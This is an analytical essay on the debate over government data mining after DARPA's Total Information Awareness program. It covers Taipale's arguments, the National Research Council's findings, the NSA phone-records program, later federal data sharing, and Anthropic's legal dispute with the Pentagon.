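Taipale said that although attacks are rare, analysts could look for the lesser acts that precede them, such as identity theft, money transfers, weapons purchases and the use of front businesses. These acts are common enough to model separately, and software could then look for people who turned up in several of the models. Analysts could also invent plausible plots, drawing on past attacks and on training material that jihadists had published online. This is a fair answer to the claim that there is nothing to learn from. But most people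 who transfer money, and even most identity thieves, are not terrorists. The more often these signs occur together for innocent reasons, the less finding several of them in one person narrows the search.

Taipale also objected to the Cato paper's comparison with marketing, where more than 90% of the people a company targets usually ignore the offer. The company can still benefit from targeting, because if it mails only to the half of a town that contains all its likely customers, it gets the same sales for half the cost. Specialists call this improvement over random selection "lift", and Taipale argued that any appreciable lift would help an agency use its investigators better. That is true when the starting odds are reasonably high, but in the example above, doubling the odds that a random adult is a terrorist would raise them from one in 240,000 to one in 120,000.

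Taipale did not dispute the basic arithmetic. His own example had a 99.9% accurate test, 300 million people and 3,000 terrorists, and it produced about 100 false positives for every terrorist. His answer was again to use several stages, and this time he relied on a 2005 study by the data mining researcher Ted Senator. Senator's *On the Efficacy of Data Mining for Security Applications* (2009) summarizes the design. It starts with a high-risk 5% of the population, whose members are ten times as likely to be terrorists, and applies two independent tests that are 99% and 99.9% accurate. With Taipale's population, the tests would flag only about 150 innocent people. At most half of the terrorists would be in the high-risk group, so investigators would have to find the others by following links from the ones they had caught.

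Harper (2007), in *Written Questions for Jim Harper*, called the high-risk group "cheating", because researchers cannot assume they know which population the terrorists are in. This seems too harsh. An agency may have good grounds for treating some people as riskier, for example because they already appear in intelligence files. But then much of the narrowing comes from earlier suspicion rather than from the pattern, and the design helps less with searching the general public. Harper also joked about "the Kevin Bacon principle", by which following links from suspect to suspect would eventually make everybody a suspect. The link analysis he favored carries the same risk if investigators follow the links far enough.

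Harper made a stronger point about the burden of proof, saying that Taipale had tried to refute the arguments against data mining without showing that it worked. He added that limiting the results to investigative use did not answer his concerns, which had already assumed that limit. He then set a rather silly standard, suggesting that data mining might be proven useful once a football team could use it to beat every opponent. Teams study statistics to gain an edge, which was all Taipale had promised from data mining.

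There was little evidence from actual use. Senator Arlen Specter mentioned a Jordanian man whom border officers had turned away in 2003, partly because of a government screening system. Officials said his hand was later found in Baghdad, handcuffed to the steering wheel of a car bomb. Harper replied that the system might only have checked records about the man, which is a subject-based search. A Homeland Security official had said that the border officer doubted the man would keep to the terms of his visa, so the officer may not have suspected terrorism.

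Taipale gave a better-documented example in a footnote, a profile for spotting airplane hijackers that a federal court considered in 1971. About 6% of the people officers searched because of the profile were armed, which is a useful success rate for a pattern. But carrying a weapon is much more common than planning an attack, and a search immediately shows whether someone is armed. An analyst looking at a suspicious set of purchases has no equally quick way to find out what they were for.

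Taipale thought the line between the two kinds of search was less clear than the Cato paper made it. In one of his examples, software searches all frequent flyer accounts for those that several people share, then checks whether any of those people is connected to a suspected terrorist. The first step relies on a pattern, but the second requires a suspect. Without the second step, the agency would have a long list of people who share accounts, most of them presumably families and colleagues.

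### The National Research Council's findings

In 2008, a committee of the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, published the fullest assessment of this question. The Department of Homeland Security and the National Science Foundation had requested the three-year study in 2005 (Schaffhauser, 2008, *Report Casts Doubt on Anti-terrorism Tools*). The committee concluded that automated identification of terrorists, by which it meant searching large databases for any unusual pattern that might indicate a plot, was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal".

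Its main reason was that ordinary people often do unusual things. They visit new places, withdraw more money than usual and call people they have never called before. Adding more kinds of data makes the problem worse, because the more facts are combined, the more likely any one person's combination is to be rare. The National Research Council thought the benefits of pattern-based mining were "likely to be minimal" when analysts have neither labeled examples to learn from nor a person or event to start from.

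The National Research Council's committee did see some uses for patterns. Software that screens airport baggage can learn from many examples, because passengers often pack forbidden items and an inspector can open the bag to check. Analysts could also search for patterns that had preceded earlier attacks, or that experts had reason to expect. Even if this caught only imitators, it would force other terrorists to use untested methods. The committee thought pattern-based mining was useful "primarily if not exclusively" for helping people decide where to send scarce investigators, and said nobody should make an arrest or deny a right because of a match alone. Taipale had taken a similar position in 2003, but the committee was stricter about when to deploy a program and rejected "it's better than doing nothing" as a sufficient reason.

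The committee was far more positive about subject-based searches. Where investigators already have a person or event of interest, it said, these searches are "certain to be very useful" for finding others. But it noted that a misdialed telephone number could make someone a person of interest by mistake.

The National Research Council found "little evidence of any effective evaluation" of whether existing programs worked. Its committee knew of no data set that included both terrorists and other people and labeled them correctly. It suggested adding the known records of the September 11 hijackers to a large database and seeing whether the software could find them. Passing this test would be a minimum requirement, since the next attack might look different.

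The committee also supported further research, as Taipale had hoped, but recommended using invented records instead of real ones. This points to a problem with his argument that doubts about the technology are a reason to study it. Tests on invented data can rule out a bad method, but only tests on real data can show that a method works in practice, and those tests intrude on people's privacy before anyone knows whether the method will help.

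Ted Senator, who was sympathetic to the technology, agreed with Jonas and Harper in 2009 that predictive mining was unlikely to work as the first step in screening the public. He acknowledged that it had not yet found patterns that could predict terrorism, and wrote that following connections from known suspects "matters more". But he thought the complaint about false positives applied only to badly designed systems, and he hoped researchers would find ways to learn from fewer examples. He also considered commercial transactions "often neither useful nor appropriate" for security work, although Poindexter had hoped to find traces of terrorists in these records.

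## What followed the end of TIA, and the article's influence

Taipale called the end of TIA a likely "pyrrhic victory" for civil liberties because he thought that other agencies would carry on the same work out of public view, and that nobody would build the privacy tools that judges and legislators would later need. He regretted the shutdown whether or not the research would have succeeded.

### Prediction and reply

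Part of this had already been reported when the article appeared in December 2003. Taipale writes that many of the projects had moved to intelligence agencies and classified programs, including one run by the Army, and that similar projects elsewhere in government were "not subject to easy review". He also points to a loophole. Bush declared that he did not regard the act's classified annex as part of the act, and a reporter whom Taipale quotes concluded that the restriction did not apply to anything in the annex. Taipale's actual prediction was that the results would be little security and "brittle privacy protection".

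Taipale cites two privacy advocates with similar worries. David Sobel of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that data analysis programs had to some extent "gone underground" and might now be harder to detect. James Dempsey, who directed the Center for Democracy and Technology, was reportedly disappointed that Congress had cut all of TIA's funding, because the research could move to less accountable agencies. Taipale says that both apparently shared his view of the shutdown. That seems right about Dempsey, but Sobel, though he regretted this side effect, called closing TIA a "very important action" and did not ask for the program back.

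Jim Harper, the Cato Institute critic, thought an early and public refusal was worth having. Harsha (2006), in *Total Information Awareness*, recalls him telling a 2004 conference that groups like his try to kill government programs while they are small because they are too hard to kill later. Harper also distrusted safeguards. In *What was in the water at Markle Foundation task force meetings?* (2004), he attacked the Markle Foundation's plan for a network to share information across government. He argued that the officials and contractors who ran such a system would gain from fewer limits and would "work quietly and diligently over years to dismantle the limits placed on them".

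Stewart Baker, a task force member and former general counsel of the NSA, replied that Markle's safeguards would add restraints to powers the government already had. In *Jim Harper replies to Stu Baker on "surveillance-industrial complex"* (2004), Harper challenged Baker to name a government program that had shrunk because its mission was complete, or had become less invasive over time.

Taipale had made much the same complaint about bans. One advantage of a ban is that Congress normally has to repeal it in public, whereas an agency can relax an internal rule without telling anyone. But Congress had weakened this ban from the start by putting part of it in a classified annex.

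### What became of TIA's components

The shutdown did stop some work. According to Fox News' *Pentagon Terror Surveillance Project Sharply Trimmed*, Congress let DARPA keep only four small parts of Poindexter's program, covering war-gaming, faster detection of biological attacks and automatic translation. One contractor, Doug Lenat of Cycorp, said the closure had left his company with an "enormous seven-figure deficit".

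Other parts survived, including some of the 18 projects in Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery, as Sniffen (2004) reported for the Associated Press in *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies*. Congress had also left alone the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), a small office at NSA headquarters that funded research for all the intelligence agencies. ARDA had its own $64 million program for analyzing huge collections of data, and at least six of its contractors and university researchers had also worked for Poindexter. Steve Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists said the whole congressional action "looks like a shell game".

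But ARDA had awarded its contracts in September 2002, a year before Congress ended TIA. The ban therefore did not create this less visible program, which would presumably have continued alongside TIA without the ban.

Two larger components did move because of the ban. National Journal's *TIA Lives On* (2006) used documents and intelligence sources to trace them to ARDA. One was the prototype meant to connect TIA's tools. The company building it under a $19 million contract told its subcontractors that "a new sponsor has come forward" and that the project was now called "Basketball". The other was Genoa II, which was meant to help analysts and policymakers anticipate attacks. ARDA renamed it "Topsail", and the work received a new $3.7 million contract as late as October 2005.

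The transfers may not have produced anything that agencies used. Basketball had funding until at least September 2004, but National Journal could not determine whether it continued after that. By February 2006, the Air Force laboratory that managed Topsail's contracts was canceling the program for lack of funds. The magazine's documents did not show that the NSA had used any TIA tool to eavesdrop on Americans.

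Taipale was right that oversight would be harder. At a Senate hearing that month, Wyden asked whether Poindexter's projects had moved to intelligence agencies. The directors of national intelligence and the FBI said they did not know. General Michael Hayden, who had recently run the NSA, said he would like to answer in closed session.

The prediction about privacy research came true almost at once. Teresa Lunt of the Palo Alto Research Center had been building the privacy appliance for Genisys, and DARPA had agreed to fund the work for three years. After the funding ended, she offered to adapt her software for ARDA. According to Sniffen's *Data mining continues amid privacy concerns* (2004), she said ARDA turned her down because it wanted to avoid any field Congress was unwilling to fund. Meanwhile, ARDA was funding data mining that closely resembled Poindexter's.

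Latanya Sweeney of Carnegie Mellon University had a similar experience. She had written software to hide patients' names in a system that monitored health records for signs of a biological attack. Officials from several agencies came to see the software but offered "zero dollars". She said the tool "just sits there unused".

Congress was only partly to blame for this. It had let DARPA continue research into detecting biological attacks, which was the purpose of Sweeney's software. In the Intelligence Authorization Act that autumn, Congress said that agencies should develop privacy safeguards "concurrently with the development of these analytic tools". ARDA could have taken that as a reason to accept Lunt's offer. ARDA would not tell the Associated Press whether it was sponsoring other privacy research, so the loss may have been smaller than it appeared.

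### ADVISE

In 2003, the Department of Homeland Security began its own large data mining project, ADVISE (Analysis, Dissemination, Visualization, Insight, and Semantic Enhancement). The software was meant to find links and patterns across many kinds of records. In early 2007, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, warned that the tool might wrongly associate people with crime or terrorism and urged the department to assess the privacy risks before going further.

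The department's inspector general and privacy office then found that staff had run pilot tests on real people's records without completing the required privacy reviews. The department canceled ADVISE in September 2007 after spending about $42 million.

Harper had expected officials to weaken safeguards over years, but the ADVISE staff skipped them during the pilot stage. Auditors could still examine ADVISE because the department running it answered their questions, and the department dropped it without a new law. That fits Taipale's view that a visible program is easier to correct. Nobody outside government could have examined Basketball in the same way.

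### The NSA's phone records

The NSA's collection of domestic phone records was much larger. Bush authorized it in October 2001, before TIA existed, so the end of TIA did not cause it. From 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, ordered phone companies to hand over their customers' call records daily. The records included the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not names or what was said.

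The program was subject-based. An analyst had to begin with a particular phone number, and an NSA official had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number was associated with a terrorist group. The analyst could then see the numbers in contact with it, the contacts of those numbers, and the contacts of those contacts. In its January 2014 report on the program, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, calculated that if every number had 75 new contacts, the third step alone would reach about 420,000 numbers (75 × 75 × 75). The NSA searched from roughly 300 numbers in 2012, which at that rate would bring in the records of over 120 million numbers. Analysts could search these collected results again without any further finding of suspicion.

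As designed, the program had several of the features Taipale wanted, including records without names and a test of suspicion before each search. But the NSA violated the suspicion requirement, the program's main rule, for more than two years. Government lawyers told the court in January 2009 that the agency had been comparing each day's new records with an alert list of almost 18,000 numbers, only about 2,000 of which had met the standard. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the agency had violated the requirement so often that the requirement had "never functioned effectively".

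The NSA then installed software that blocked searches from unapproved numbers. This is some of the best evidence for Taipale's thesis, because the agency turned to code to enforce a written rule that had failed. The software did not limit the collection itself, though, and the public learned of the program's scale only when Edward Snowden leaked a court order in June 2013.

The Oversight Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made "a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation". In one case the program had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the Board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. The Board concluded, by three votes to two, that the program lacked an adequate basis in statute and should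 end.

These results are of little use in judging pattern-based mining, which the program did not attempt. They are a bigger problem for the critics who had recommended following links from known suspects. But the Board explained that the records mostly duplicated what investigators could get by asking phone companies about a particular suspect. That is an argument against collecting everyone's records in advance, which is not necessary for following links.

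Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, leaving the records with the phone companies and requiring the court to approve each search term. The NSA suspended the smaller replacement program in 2019, after phone companies had sent it records it had no authority to receive. Harper had challenged Baker to find a program that had become less invasive, and this one eventually did, as the result of a leak.

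### The article's influence

Later writers cited the article mainly for its "pyrrhic" passage and for rule-based processing. The National Academies quoted the passage at length in 2008 and largely agreed, observing that data mining had continued while research on privacy technology had not. *Data Mining and Internet Profiling* (Rubinstein, Lee and Schwartz, 2008) divided credit fairly, citing Taipale for rule-based processing, DARPA's 2002 study for selective revelation, and Rosenzweig for requiring a judge's approval before an analyst learns a name.

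Rubinstein and colleagues wrote that by 2008 policy experts generally agreed that data mining could be useful but needed legal authorization, access controls, hidden identities, audits and a way to correct false positives. This is close to Taipale's position, but they credited the Pentagon's Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee, which was set up to study TIA, with setting the agenda.

That committee's final report, dated March 1, 2004, called TIA "a flawed effort to achieve worthwhile ends", in a passage quoted by ASIS International's *Digging Deeper into Data Mining* (2004). The committee wanted agency heads to authorize data mining in writing and to show that the rate of false positives was acceptably low. It also wanted some searches involving identifiable Americans to require an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Taipale would have welcomed most of this, but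 there is no known evidence that the committee got it from him. It had started work in February 2003, seven months before he announced his final draft, and the main ideas were already in DARPA's study and the Markle Foundation's first report. These ideas also appealed to people on both sides of the TIA dispute. In May 2004 Dempsey and Rosenzweig co-wrote *Technologies That Can Protect Privacy as Information Is Shared to Combat Terrorism*.

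LittleSis, a database of the affiliations of influential people, lists Taipale as a member of the Markle Foundation's Task Force on National Security in the Information Age. The biographical note in his 2003 article does not mention this, so he may have joined later. The article cites the task force's first two reports, so at that stage Markle seems to have influenced Taipale rather than the other way around.

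The case that Taipale influenced the Federal Agency Data Mining Reporting Act of 2007 is weaker than the timing suggests. Congress passed the act seven months after he testified to the Senate. It requires agencies to report each year on their pattern-based searches for signs of terrorism or crime, including how well the searches work and how they affect privacy. It excludes subject-based searches, and Taipale had distinguished between the two kinds of search in 2003. But Senator Russ Feingold had introduced an earlier reporting bill in July 2003, before the article came out, and by 2007 many other people were drawing the same distinction.

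The distinction also limited what Congress learned. Because NSA analysts started from a particular phone number, their searches fell outside the act's definition of data mining, even though the agency collected the records of millions of people who were not under suspicion.

### Joining the government's databases

Taipale thought it "unlikely" that the government would build a single central database, and said it should not. He argued that a central copy would quickly go out of date, that the public had already rejected the idea twice, and that the agencies and companies that held the records would not give up control of them. He added that networks had removed the need for a central database, since software could search many databases together.

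In March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agency heads to eliminate "information silos" by removing barriers to sharing unclassified records. In April the Internal Revenue Service agreed to check names from immigration officials against its taxpayer files. Homeland Security connected SAVE, its system for verifying immigration status, to Social Security records, which let states check their voter rolls in bulk. In June the Supreme Court allowed staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, to see Social Security records while a lawsuit over their access continued.

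None of these measures put everything into one file, so the forecast has held in a literal sense. Taipale was also right that officials could get much of the same power by connecting separate systems. His design relied on separate owners applying their own rules, but he was wrong to suppose that they would keep control of their records, at least inside the federal government, where a president can order agency heads to share. The government also used these projects for immigration enforcement, fraud control and voter checks, well beyond the narrow set of dangers for which he thought a political consensus might exist.

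The dispute over tax records shows that the courts could still resist data sharing. In May 2025 a federal judge in Washington refused to block the tax agency's agreement to share records with the immigration authorities. In November another judge halted the sharing, finding that the agency had disclosed addresses without meeting the conditions in the tax confidentiality statute. Congress had written those conditions in the 1970s, and they did not depend on any software.

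### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Taipale worried that commercial tools might lack privacy features. He did not discuss a seller that wanted tighter limits than its customer, as the AI company Anthropic later did. Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

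The courts have disagreed about the penalty. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. In October The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the company had asked all the court's judges to reconsider. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

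The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A supplier needs some such ability to enforce a limit technically after the sale, so under this ruling that ability can count against a company that offers such protection. Google was in a stronger position with its location history because it held the records the police wanted and could move them out of its own reach. Anthropic supplied a tool, and the government could use another company's model on records it already had.
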